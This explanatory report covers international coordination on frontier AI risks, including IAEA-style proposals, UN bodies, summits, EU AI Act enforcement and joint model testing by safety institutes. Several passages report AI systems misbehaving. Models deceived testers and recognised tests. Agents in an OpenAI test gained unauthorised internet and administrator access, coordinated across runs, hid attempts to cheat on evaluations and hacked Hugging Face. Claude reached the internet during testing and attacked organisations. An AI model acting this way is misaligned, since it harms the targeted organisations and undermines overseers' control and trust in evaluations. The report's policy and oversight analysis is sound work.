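# International coordination on frontier AI risks, and the prospects for an IAEA-style agency or a shared cyber-risk regime

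## Why would countries need to coordinate on frontier AI, and what is meant by an "IAEA for AI"?

International coordination on frontier AI means governments working together to manage the risks of the most capable AI systems. A few companies, nearly all in the United States and China, build these systems, but their misuse or failure could harm people in any country. Proposals range from agreed channels for governments to warn each other to a world body with inspectors. Such a body is often modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, which promotes civilian nuclear technology and checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Its system of declarations, accounting, monitoring and inspection is called safeguards.

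### Who can have a frontier model

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at a given time, so a frontier model one year may be ordinary the next. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are among the leading American developers, and DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot are among the Chinese ones. The group is small mostly because training and running these models takes so much compute, the processing power supplied by specialised chips. Developers measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single arithmetic step. A common rule of thumb estimates the total as six times the number of parameters (the numerical values that training adjusts) times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training text. By this rule, training a model with 500 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which means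 many thousands of chips running for months. Data centres on that scale are large and costly and use a lot of electricity, which is why so many plans for oversight involve compute.

Compute largely determines who reaches a given level of capability first, but it has less effect on who has that capability a year later. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can run or change it. The developer cannot recall copies, and users can retrain them to remove safeguards against misuse. Distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of a stronger one, lets a developer reproduce part of a rival's capability without the rival's weights or compute budget. An agreement that covered only the owners of the biggest data centres would probably cover the places where dangerous capabilities first appear, but it could miss many of the places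 they later spread to.

### Three kinds of harm that cross borders

AI-assisted cyberattack is the harm with the most evidence so far. A model that can read code can search it for vulnerabilities, which are flaws an attacker can use to break in or cause damage, and then write a program to exploit them. Hospitals, banks and power companies in different countries run much of the same software, so one vulnerability can expose them all. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could no longer rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in one of its models, according to *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* (Bilge, 2026), written for the campaign group ControlAI. "Critical" is the top rating on OpenAI's own scale, though failing to rule out a capability is weaker evidence than finding it. A month earlier Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had called existing cyber risks "warning shots"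 in an interview with Axios (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026).

Help with biological or chemical weapons is more of a forecast. The worry is that a model could guide someone without specialist training through steps that used to need a specialist. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a summit in Delhi in February 2026 that extremely capable open-source "biomodels" were coming and could help people create new pathogens (Digital Watch, *Keynote-Sam Altman*, 2026). A pathogen can spread across borders by itself, while a chemical agent does most of its damage near where it is released, so the cross-border risk there comes from the spread of the model. A scheme that covers only frontier models could miss the biomodels Altman described, because a specialised model of genes or proteins can be dangerous in its field while being far smaller than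 a frontier model.

Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer reliably steer, constrain or stop an AI system. UNRIC's *From AI to 'killer robots'* reports that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN-backed Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, pointed to tests in which frontier models could deceive people and recognise when they were being tested. Test results are among the main evidence one government could show another that a model is safe, and that evidence is much weaker if the model behaves well only when it recognises a test. A real incident occurred in the summer of 2026, when AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test that OpenAI was running. Aguirre (2026) recounts it in *Statement* on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group. The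 incident counts as both a cyberattack and a failure of control, so the two categories overlap.

### How one country's release becomes another's problem

Suppose Britain tests every biology model that British laboratories want to release and holds back any that would help someone make a pathogen. A laboratory in another country publishes the weights of a similar model without testing it. Someone in a third country downloads the model, removes any safeguards and uses it to cause an outbreak, and air travellers carry the disease to Britain within days. Britain's testing worked as intended but could not prevent this, because it covered only British laboratories.

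Economists call such a cost an externality, and it helps explain why the laboratory's own government may not step in. Suppose the release brings that country benefits worth 10 and causes expected damage worth 30, spread evenly over ten countries, including its own. Its government weighs the benefit of 10 against its own country's share of the damage, which is 3, and allows the release, even though the ten countries together are worse off by 20. Competition makes this worse, because a government that tightens its rules alone may lose business to one that does not. UN Secretary-General António Guterres warned of this on 16 September 2026, when he said the world could not afford "a race to the bottom on AI safety" (AsiaOne, *UN chief urges global AI co-operation*, 2026).

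Countries can do a good deal alone. Aguirre wanted every country to license developers, make their executives criminally liable for significant harm, and bar companies that fail basic safety requirements from its market. The threat of exclusion should work on a company that wants to sell to British customers, but it does little about a file that anyone can download, or an attacker abroad who never meant to sell anything. In the example, Britain would want other governments to provide an early warning, a test before the release, or a ban on releasing such models. These measures would place very different demands on the country where the laboratory is based.

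### Four things "coordination" can mean

In rising order of what they demand:

- Sharing information. Governments tell one another about serious incidents, near misses and vulnerabilities. Guterres asked for more openness of this sort at a summit in Barbados in November 2026, so that countries could learn from one another's failures, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The price is embarrassment, and sometimes the exposure of a weakness that nobody has yet fixed.
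- Testing models together. Evaluators from several countries agree on methods, or examine the same model. Developers have to open their models to them, and governments have to share findings that may touch national security. Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face asked the UN Security Council for common testing standards on 23 September 2026, along with better disclosure of incidents.
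- Agreeing norms. Governments promise to do certain things or to refrain from them, and trust each other to keep the promise. That same week 22 countries, with Finland and Norway in the lead, adopted a declaration that AI must stay under human control.
- Verifying binding limits. Governments accept a legal limit, for instance on the size of training runs, together with verification: checking, by technical or human means, that each party is doing what it promised. Somebody from outside then has to see data centres, records or models that their owners would rather keep private.

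The order assumes that governments intend to keep the commitments they sign. A loosely worded declaration can require less of a government than a single joint test, while a norm that actually stopped a country from releasing a valuable model would require far more.

The widest gap is between norms and verified limits, and an "IAEA for AI", taken literally, would involve verified limits. At the Delhi summit the United States endorsed a declaration that refers to "voluntary" and "non-binding" frameworks. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* interprets this as a possible opening for soft cooperation from an administration that rejects binding international rules and new governance bodies. President Trump repeated that rejection at the UN in September.

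### Where the phrase "IAEA for AI" comes from

OpenAI's leaders gave the comparison its best-known form in the spring of 2023. The company had already made it at a US Senate hearing, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence*. On 22 May, Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) that efforts to build superintelligence, meaning future AI far beyond human ability, would probably need "something like an IAEA" eventually. (Their usage differs from that of the Trump administration, which has used "super intelligence" as a name for all AI since September 2026.)

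They proposed that the authority oversee only projects above some threshold of capability, or of resources such as compute. It could inspect these projects' systems, require audits, test whether they met safety standards, limit how widely developers deployed a model, and set the level of security they had to maintain. They thought that tracking compute and energy use gave some hope of making this practicable. They also suggested that such a body might back a collective agreement to limit how fast frontier capability grows each year. Companies could begin by adopting parts of the scheme voluntarily, and individual countries could then put it into law. Projects below the threshold would face no licences or audits of this kind, and each country would still decide for itself what an AI may say. They did not intend the scheme for the models of 2023, whose risks they thought comparable to those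 of other internet technologies.

Within months the comparison was common. RSIS's *Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2023), a commentary from a Singapore school of international studies, noted numerous calls for a body modeled on the IAEA but cautioned that nuclear technology and AI do not match one to one. Chatham House, the London policy institute, mentions two other models, neither of which conducts inspections: the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses research for governments, and CERN, the European physics laboratory where countries do research jointly.

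Altman returned to the idea in Delhi on 19 February 2026, but with much less detail. "We expect the world may need something like the IAEA", he said, for "international coordination of AI", and it should be able to respond rapidly as circumstances changed. He did not mention inspections, audits or thresholds. *OpenAI's Altman says world 'urgently' needs AI regulation* (2026), an AFP report published by Independent on Saturday, led with the urgency, but Altman had applied that word to regulation and safeguards in general, and said only that the world "may" need an IAEA-style agency. In much of the speech, he also warned against concentrating control of AI in one company or country, and he did not explain how an international body strong enough to restrain developers would fit with that.

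On 16 September 2026 Ivonne A-Baki, a candidate to succeed Guterres as UN Secretary-General, called for the world to regulate AI in the same way as nuclear weapons. Tonga had nominated A-Baki, an Ecuadorian-Lebanese diplomat and former Ecuadorian trade minister. AFP's interview with her appeared in English as Digital Journal's *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026) and in Lithuanian as Lrytas' *Kandidatė į JT vadoves* (2026). She named no agency, so the interview does not show that she supports an IAEA for AI. She said that a third world war would be fought with AI as well as nuclear weapons, and that the United States and China had to reach an agreement on the technology. Such an agreement sounds closer to the arms-control treaties between Washington and Moscow than to the IAEA, whose inspectors mainly check civilian nuclear material and have never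 been responsible for limiting the great powers' arsenals.

Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, was running for UN Secretary-General. According to Envoy's *AI Will Test the Next UN Secretary-General*, he has offered relatively little on how to govern AI, which he calls "in and by itself neutral".

### A forum, a standards body or an inspectorate

The term "IAEA for AI" is confusing partly because the IAEA does several jobs. It hosts talks among its member states, publishes safety standards, and inspects nuclear sites. Someone who calls for an IAEA for AI may want any one of these.

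Altman's wording in Delhi fits a forum where governments exchange warnings and quickly decide how to respond. Members would need to do little more than attend and be reasonably honest. A standards body would go further and settle how to test a model and what counts as passing. Hassabis proposed a body of this kind in July 2026, starting in one country. As Axios described it, this would be an American watchdog funded by the industry, staffed by technical experts and answerable to the US government. It could screen the most advanced models and coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if the dangers mounted. Hassabis presented it as a starting point for shared international standards. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action* pointed out that China has no clear reason to follow an American standards body.

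OpenAI's leaders described an inspectorate in 2023. In October 2026, roughly 400 scientists asked for an international safety body to police advanced AI and isolate models from the internet, according to Antonelli's *Cientistas pedem órgão global para fiscalizar sistemas de IA avançada* (2026), and they seem to have meant an inspectorate too. In Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to agree within a year on a framework with "independent and credible oversight", and he suggested starting with shared safety measures and a testing regime, according to Dominican Republic Post's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight* (2026). His proposal is harder to classify, because "oversight" could mean a panel that reads companies' reports or inspectors with a right of entry.

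The usual objection to an "IAEA for AI" is that inspectors could not verify compliance. Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher at the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, was responding to calls for a comprehensive ban when he called such an agency unlikely because verification is technically "practically impossible". In Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026), he cites the secrecy around advanced work, the large number of users, and the speed with which a technology with civilian and military uses spreads into other systems. A comprehensive ban would have to cover all those users, but under the 2023 design the agency would have monitored only the few developers above a threshold. That looks much easier, at least until open weights or distillation give people below the threshold the same capabilities.

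## What international arrangements exist today, and what powers do they have?

The inspectorate that OpenAI's leaders described in 2023 does not exist. Since then, governments have mostly set up discussion forums and signed documents. The US-China dialogue and the network of government institutes that test models have no right of inspection. The European Commission comes closest to being an inspector with power over foreign developers, but it enforces a regional law, the EU AI Act.

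### The UN's scientific panel

On 26 August 2025, the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the UN describes as the first global scientific body on the subject. Its 40 experts first met on 3 March 2026. They review existing research and write a yearly report on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, with shorter thematic briefs between reports. Their mandate excludes military uses. They cannot demand documents from a developer, require access to a model or enter a company's premises.

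In their preliminary report, published on 1 July 2026, the experts warned that AI could do catastrophic harm with or without deliberate misuse, as UNRIC reported. They avoided recommending particular policies, according to the technology site The Stack, but they criticised how companies establish that a model is safe. Medicines and aircraft go through standard assessments by independent third parties. Without something similar for AI, the experts wrote, assurance of safety "largely depends on developer goodwill". Much of the panel's own evidence has the same weakness, because its members can review only what developers and outside researchers choose to share.

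The first thematic brief followed on 21 September and covered the group of AI agents that hacked Hugging Face during OpenAI's test. Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026) gives the main findings. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They coordinated across separate test runs through an internal software tool not designed for that purpose, gained internet and administrator access without permission, and hid attempts to cheat on cybersecurity evaluations. Yoshua Bengio, the panel's co-chair, said researchers had long expected loss of control to require a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allows it, and that all three had now come together in a real system. The experts also found lapses in basic cybersecurity practice, which is a more ordinary explanation for part of what happened.

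The brief appeared about two months after OpenAI disclosed the breach, which is quick for the UN. But thematic briefs get less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports, as Tony Oweke, a former UN negotiator on AI for a bloc of 134 developing countries, points out in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026).

Oweke also describes a dispute over who should have influence on the panel. Developing countries wanted governments to give it some administrative guidance and to have a larger role in nominating experts. Richer countries opposed any channel through which governments might interfere. Both sides wanted to keep technology companies out, but four of the 40 experts work mainly for large American ones. Governments also tried to limit the UN's role to administrative support, because UN agencies compete for mandates and money. They could not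 agree on detailed operating principles, so they passed a vague resolution that left open how the panel would set its own rules.

### The Global Dialogue on AI Governance

The panel's reports feed into the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a conference that first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Every UN member state can take part, and about 4,000 delegates attended, including company representatives and researchers. Guterres told them that "safety travels with the technology" once countries share testing methods and rules on who is responsible for harm.

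Guterres announced several initiatives at the meeting. The most specific was a child safety pledge, which would commit companies to child-specific safety testing and independent oversight for any AI system they deploy that children can use. He also announced a network to help countries build AI expertise, supported by more than 20 governments, a Global Fund for AI, and a scheme for disclosing AI's environmental impact. The UN cannot compel companies to adopt any of these measures.

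A second Dialogue will take place in New York in May 2027. The Stack saw signs that UN leaders would press governments to start considering a treaty there. Even if governments agreed on a text, each state would then decide whether to ratify it and write it into domestic law. Guterres will have left office by the time of the Dialogue. Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* that the choice of his successor is critical to whether this work keeps its momentum. Their organisation, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, proposed an international panel before the UN created one, so they have a stake in the work.

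### The summits, from Bletchley to Delhi

Outside the UN, governments have held four AI summits. Britain hosted the first, a closed event about the risks of advanced AI, at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Twenty-eight countries and the EU signed a declaration there. Safety was still the main subject in Seoul in 2024, where leading developers made voluntary commitments on safety assessments and thresholds for dangerous capabilities. The theme changed to "action" in Paris in February 2025, where US Vice President JD Vance spoke of "hand-wringing about safety" and the United States did not join the closing statement.

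The Delhi summit of February 2026 focused on AI adoption. India admitted 300,000 people, and Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) describes the event as more of a trade show than a policy conference. The declaration is mainly about spreading the benefits of AI through "wide-scale adoption", and one sentence describes secure and trustworthy AI as a foundation for that. The United States rejects global governance of AI, but it joined 91 countries and international organisations, including China and the EU, in signing the declaration.

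Brookings attributes the change of subject to countries that want to use AI and fear that costs and regulation will shut them out. The change probably also made the declaration easier to sign. Far more governments endorsed the Delhi text than the Bletchley one, but its promise to encourage adoption requires almost nothing of frontier developers.

Some of the safety work has continued since the change. Before the Delhi summit, Britain released a new edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, in which a panel of experts led by Bengio reviewed the evidence on capabilities, risks and testing. Bengio now has a leading role in two international scientific assessments, which cover many of the same topics. Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva in 2027.

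### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, has produced the first international AI treaty meant to be legally binding. The Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law opened for signature on 5 September 2024. It had 21 signatories when Albania signed on 15 June 2026, according to the Council of Europe (2026), including some from outside Europe, such as Canada, Israel and Japan.

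The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them by member states of the Council of Europe, according to the legal journal eucrim. The EU ratified it on 15 May 2026, which counts towards the five but not the three because the EU is not a member state. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, which includes Albania's signature, gives no date of entry into force for the EU, so the convention was not yet binding on anyone at the time of that record.

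Even in force, the convention would do little about most of the dangers discussed so far. Its purpose is to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Governments that ratify it can choose how to deal with private companies, and they need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. They report to one another on what they have done, but the convention provides for no inspections of developers and no fines. It shows that several dozen governments can negotiate a binding text on AI, at least when it leaves most of the enforcement to them.

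### Company reports to the OECD

In 2023 the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, agreed on principles and a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers, known as the Hiroshima process. Around the time of the Paris summit in 2025, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, launched a reporting framework to support the code. Developers that volunteer answer standard questions about how they identify and manage risks, and the OECD publishes the answers.

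Readers can compare companies this way, and a company may find it harder to quietly drop a safety practice it has described in public. But the OECD has no power to check the answers against a model or a company's records, and a developer with something to hide can stay out. Brookings and the Center for Democracy and Technology evaluated the responses and suggested ways to strengthen the framework and improve the quality of companies' disclosures. A second version that would incorporate some of these suggestions was in preparation in early 2026.

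### The World AI Cooperation Organization

On 16 July 2026, the eve of that year's World AI Conference, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed at the 2025 conference. The founders include Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries (Stan, 2026, *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*). The United States is not a member. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the ceremony, which gave the organisation some UN recognition, but it is not a UN body.

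The World AI Cooperation Organization will be an independent intergovernmental organisation headquartered in Shanghai, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Its stated aims are to promote cooperation and global governance and to ensure that AI is "beneficial, safe and fair". Xinhua's account mentions no limits on what members may build and no right to examine models, visit sites or impose penalties. Countries often need to ratify such agreements after signing them, so the organisation may not be operating yet.

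It could still become useful to China's partners as a source of training, tools and technical standards. But it has an obvious gap as a check on frontier developers, because the American companies are outside it and the Chinese ones answer to the government that hosts it.

### How the EU reaches foreign developers

The EU AI Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever it is based. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore have to comply with its rules on transparency and reducing risk if they want European customers. These rules took effect in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them through its AI Office since 2 August 2026.

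The Commission can enforce the Act in steps, first asking a company for documents and information. If the answers are not enough to judge compliance, or if the Commission suspects a serious risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and request access through an API or to the source code. It can then require the company to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act's articles on general-purpose models give the Commission no express power to enter a company's premises, so it can inspect a model more easily than a data centre.

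The first test of these powers concerns the incidents of summer 2026. In July, OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. Anthropic also said that its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. In October, the Commission sent both companies requests for information, asking for more detail about the breaches and whether they had affected any organisations in the EU (Stanciuc 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

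On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or be delayed until January. A Commission spokesperson told Bloomberg that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. As of 6 December, the Commission had not announced a formal investigation, a finding or a fine.

The companies may have a good defence, because the Act exempts research activities and both incidents happened during tests. Euronews, in *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), asked whether the law covers models that escape from a testing environment, and Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reported that lawyers contested its reach. Bloomberg's sources suggested getting round the exemption by treating the incidents as a failure to assess risk properly during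 internal research. If that argument fails, the strongest power any outside authority has over these developers would mostly begin when a model goes on sale, and the summer's incidents happened before then.

The Commission's leverage also depends on the size of the EU market. A company that earns a lot in Europe will hesitate to leave, but one that never sells there has much less to fear from a fine.

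### The arrangements compared

| Arrangement | Who takes part | Start | Binding? | Access to models | Site inspections | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts | Created August 2025; first met March 2026 | No | No | No | No |
| UN Global Dialogue | All UN member states | July 2026 | No | No | No | No |
| AI summits | 28 countries and the EU signed at Bletchley; about 90 countries and organisations in Delhi | November 2023 | No | No | No | No |
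| Council of Europe convention | 21 signatories by June 2026 | Opened September 2024 | On countries that ratify, once in force | No | No | No |
| G7/OECD reporting framework | Developers that volunteer | 2025 | No | No, only written answers | No | No |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | 29 founding countries | Agreement signed July 2026 | Founding agreement only; no announced limits on AI | None announced | None announced | None announced |
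| EU AI Act (regional law) | 27 EU countries; covers foreign companies that sell there | Enforcement since August 2026 | Yes | Yes | No express power for general-purpose models | Up to 3% of worldwide yearly sales or €15 million, whichever is higher |

### Taking part is more common than warning each other

Membership lists don't show much about how closely countries work together. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) tried to measure this for 24 countries in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, as part of a wider assessment for the World Internet Conference, an organisation in Beijing. Using public evidence up to 31 August 2026, they put each country in one of five tiers (S, A, B, C and D, with S the highest) on each of 22 indicators. They treated S and A as "relatively stable arrangements". They deliberately gave no country an overall score or rank.

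One indicator covers participation in international mechanisms. The researchers checked six facts about each country:

- membership of a specialist body on AI safety or governance;
- participation in AI governance through the UN, the OECD or a similar organisation since 2024;
- participating membership of the main international committee on AI standards;
- a signature on a joint international statement on AI;
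- participation in joint evaluations or shared evaluation methods;
- hosting an international conference on AI governance since 2024.

Countries had to meet all six criteria for tier S. They had to take part in both multilateral governance and the standards committee for tier A, and also either belong to a specialist body, join evaluations or have hosted a conference. More than half of the 24 countries reached tier S or A.

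A separate indicator covers how countries respond when something goes wrong. Tier A required a country to have joined a multinational exercise with an AI scenario, and either to have an information-sharing arrangement that explicitly covers AI or to have issued a joint warning or guidance with foreign institutions. Tier S required all three. Fewer than 30% of countries, at most seven, reached either tier. Only about a quarter had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses.

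The participation grade is generous, because a country could get an A by attending UN meetings, sitting on the standards committee and hosting one conference, without ever testing a model or warning a neighbour. The low figures for warnings and exercises could partly reflect secrecy, since governments may share such information without saying so publicly, and Qiao and colleagues caution that a failure to find evidence of an arrangement does not prove that it is missing. Even allowing generously for secrecy, governments seem to have found it much easier to take part in meetings and committees than to build the routines they would need in an emergency.

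### Does shared science have to come first?

Critics are right that the UN panel and the Dialogue cannot stop a release. The Stack notes that the UN has very limited direct power to enforce even the rules that governments have agreed to. The UN usually provides a forum where states negotiate treaties. Critics can also point out that companies are moving much faster than the conferences, since the next Dialogue is ten months after the first.

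Supporters reply that governments have to agree on the problem before they can agree on limits. Oweke argues that a scientific body can galvanise collective action when scientists find it credible and governments consider it legitimate, citing climate change and biodiversity as examples. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has never had the power to regulate emissions either. Governments founded it in 1988, and it published its first report in 1990. In 1992 governments adopted the UN climate convention, which set up a permanent negotiation but no binding national limits on emissions. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding limits, but only for richer countries, and took effect in 2005 without the United States. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, nearly every country promised to act, but each sets its own target.

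This history partly supports the case. The reports gave negotiators a common account of the problem, and it is hard to imagine the treaties without one. But global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are now more than 50% higher than in 1990, and binding limits took effect only 15 years after the first report. A similar delay would put binding limits on AI in 2041.

The UN's AI panel reports faster than the IPCC but may have less influence. An IPCC assessment takes six to seven years, partly because governments help define the questions, review drafts and approve the summary for policymakers. Governments can obstruct this process for political reasons, but they cannot easily dismiss a summary they have approved. The AI panel reports every year and has no government approval stage. Its experts can write things that the US or Chinese government would have struck out, but either government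 can ignore them with few consequences.

Access to evidence is a bigger difference. Scientists can measure carbon dioxide in the air without an oil company's permission, but they can't find out what an unreleased frontier model can do unless the developer cooperates or a government requires it to. The panel's lack of power therefore limits its science as well as its ability to enforce anything, and waiting for the science to mature will not fix that. It may make sense to give independent evaluators access to models first, so that the panel has better evidence to assess than published research.

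## Can governments test frontier models together?

Some governments already test models together, on a small scale. Nine countries and the EU belong to a network of government testing institutes, known as AI safety institutes or AI security institutes. The network published three joint exercises between November 2024 and July 2025. Its members ran them to learn how to test models and did not use the results to decide whether a developer could release one.

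### What a joint evaluation involves

Suppose the British and Japanese institutes want to know whether a new model can break into a company's network without human help. They have to agree on five things:

1. Access. The developer may let testers send prompts and read the answers, or it may also switch off the filters that block dangerous requests. If only one institute gets the model without filters, the two are really testing different products.
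2. Tasks. Both institutes need the same tasks, and the tasks have to measure the ability in question. A model may have seen published tasks in training, so testers often keep some private.
3. Settings. These include the tools the model can use, the number of attempts, the amount of text it may produce and the "temperature", which controls how random its answers are.
4. Scoring. The institutes define success and choose a grader. This is often another AI model, whose grades people then check on a sample.
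5. Comparison and disclosure. The institutes compare their scores, and then their logs to find out why the scores differ. They also need a rule on who learns what, because a developer needs details to fix a weakness and an attacker could use the same details.

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the first guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends that scoring always be the same. It allows prompts and settings to differ if the aim is to find the most a model can do, since a prompt that suits one model can make another look weak. Tests for dangerous capabilities usually have that aim, so two institutes can both follow the guidance and still get different scores.

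### A network without China

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator, according to Britain's technology ministry (DSIT, 2025). The new name omits the word "safety". *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, describes a new focus on the science of evaluation. This purpose is narrower and probably easier for the Trump administration to support.

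China is not a member of the network. NIST, the American standards agency, lists countering "authoritarian influence" among the aims of its institute, CAISI, which makes an invitation unlikely. It is also unclear who would represent China. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that China has several ministries and technical networks with an interest in frontier AI, but no body with clear authority to evaluate its risks. Outside the network, Chinese researchers do work with foreign colleagues on these risks. The report by Qiao and colleagues, led by three researchers from two Beijing institutions and Cambridge, calls for coordinated evaluations whose results other countries can compare and review.

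### Three laboratories, one model

For the pilot exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) published their results on two public tests. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems, and SQuAD2.0 checks whether a model invents answers to questions that a given text does not answer.

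| Institute | GSM8K, % correct | SQuAD2.0, F1 score | Approach on SQuAD2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9, corrected to 96.2 | 77.5 | Four examples, basic instructions |
| Britain | 94.8 | 73.3 | No examples, basic instructions |
| United States | 96.4 | 82.7 | No examples, step-by-step reasoning, detailed instructions |

On GSM8K, Singapore and the United States gave the model the same eight worked examples, but their first scores differed by 6.5 points. The teams shared code and read each other's transcripts, and traced the gap to limits on answer length and to the software that extracts the final answer. A model can solve a problem and still be marked wrong if the limit cuts it off too early or the software misses its answer. Singapore's corrected score nearly matches the American one. The British score is still 1.6 points lower than the American, which is more than the two institutes'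 stated margins of error combined (0.6 and 0.5).

The Americans got a higher F1 score on SQuAD2.0 because they spent more time on their prompts, not because anyone made a mistake. The F1 score combines how much of the model's answer was right with how much of the right answer it gave. If governments had agreed that a score above 80 required extra safeguards, only the American result would have triggered them.

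The second exercise, in February 2025, covered ten languages and two more open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. The institutes translated over 6,000 prompts to see whether safeguards against crime, privacy violations and similar harms held outside English. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua et al., 2026) found that the safeguards were usually slightly weaker in other languages, but within about 10–15% of the English results. Singapore ran the tests in every language, while Japan and Australia repeated them in Japanese and Mandarin to see whether a different computing set-up changed the results. Most results came from a single run. For a separate cybersecurity test, the members agreed on prompts in advance and used one British software tool. *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (International Network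 of AI Safety Institutes, 2025) reports that this saved time.

### Agents are harder to compare

The third exercise, in July 2025, tested AI agents. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some asked an agent to commit fraud, while others tried to trick it into leaking private information. One model behaved safely in about 46% of tasks on average and the other in about 23%. Two AI models also graded the agents' work. Depending on the language, one disagreed with human graders in 15–36% of cases and the other in 23–41%. The AI graders were usually more lenient. Two institutes could therefore report very different levels of safety from the same transcripts if one used human graders and the other used a model.

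The Canadian institute found a different problem in Farsi, where agents often left harmful tasks half finished, apparently because they could not use the translated tools. The institute expects these models to become less safe in Farsi as they become more capable, so a good safety score today could be misleading.

Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office also ran two models on hacking exercises, using software from the American institute, although the United States did not take part. A keyword search suggested that faults in the test environment, such as missing files or failed connections, had affected 40% of one model's failed attempts on one test and 13% of the other's. One task gave the wrong file name, which alone caused four failures in ten attempts. Errors like these make a model look less dangerous than it is, which is worse in a safety test than making it look more dangerous.

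The results suggest that institutes can reproduce each other's work on simple public tests, as long as they share their code and logs. The evidence is much weaker for agents, and none of the published exercises included a joint test of an unreleased frontier model. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) found no published joint exercise after the third. The network instead completed its guidance in July 2026, which does not cover agents, attempts to defeat safeguards, or how to interpret results. Members plan to work on agents next.

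### Why the important tests are the hardest to share

The first two exercises used models that anyone could download. For an unreleased frontier model, testers outside the EU mostly depend on the developer's permission. CAISI has voluntary agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI, so each company can decide how much access to give and when to end it. The developer also has to trust every additional institute to protect its model.

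Governments also keep many of the tests secret, and a foreign government cannot repeat a test if it is not allowed to see the questions. According to Asia Society, American nuclear laboratories have tested Anthropic's models in a Top Secret environment since April 2024 to find out whether the models could help someone build a nuclear or radiological weapon.

Sharing even the results of a test can be dangerous. A full report on a model that helped design a pathogen might show which steps the model got right and which prompts got past its safeguards. Canada's institute argues for openness about methods but would withhold biological, chemical and cyber datasets and details of successful jailbreaks, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The network's members agree that others should in principle be able to repeat an evaluation,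 but they have not settled what to share when sharing would spread a dangerous capability.

Governments could compromise by sharing only a classified score, but without the logs, their allies would be relying almost entirely on the tester's competence. Singapore's first score of 89.9% looked plausible, and the teams found the error only by reading transcripts.

### The American 30-day window

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on early government access to frontier models (summarised in Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, 2026). Under the order, federal agencies create a classified test of cyber capabilities, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then voluntarily give the government access for up to 30 days,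 with protection for their trade secrets.

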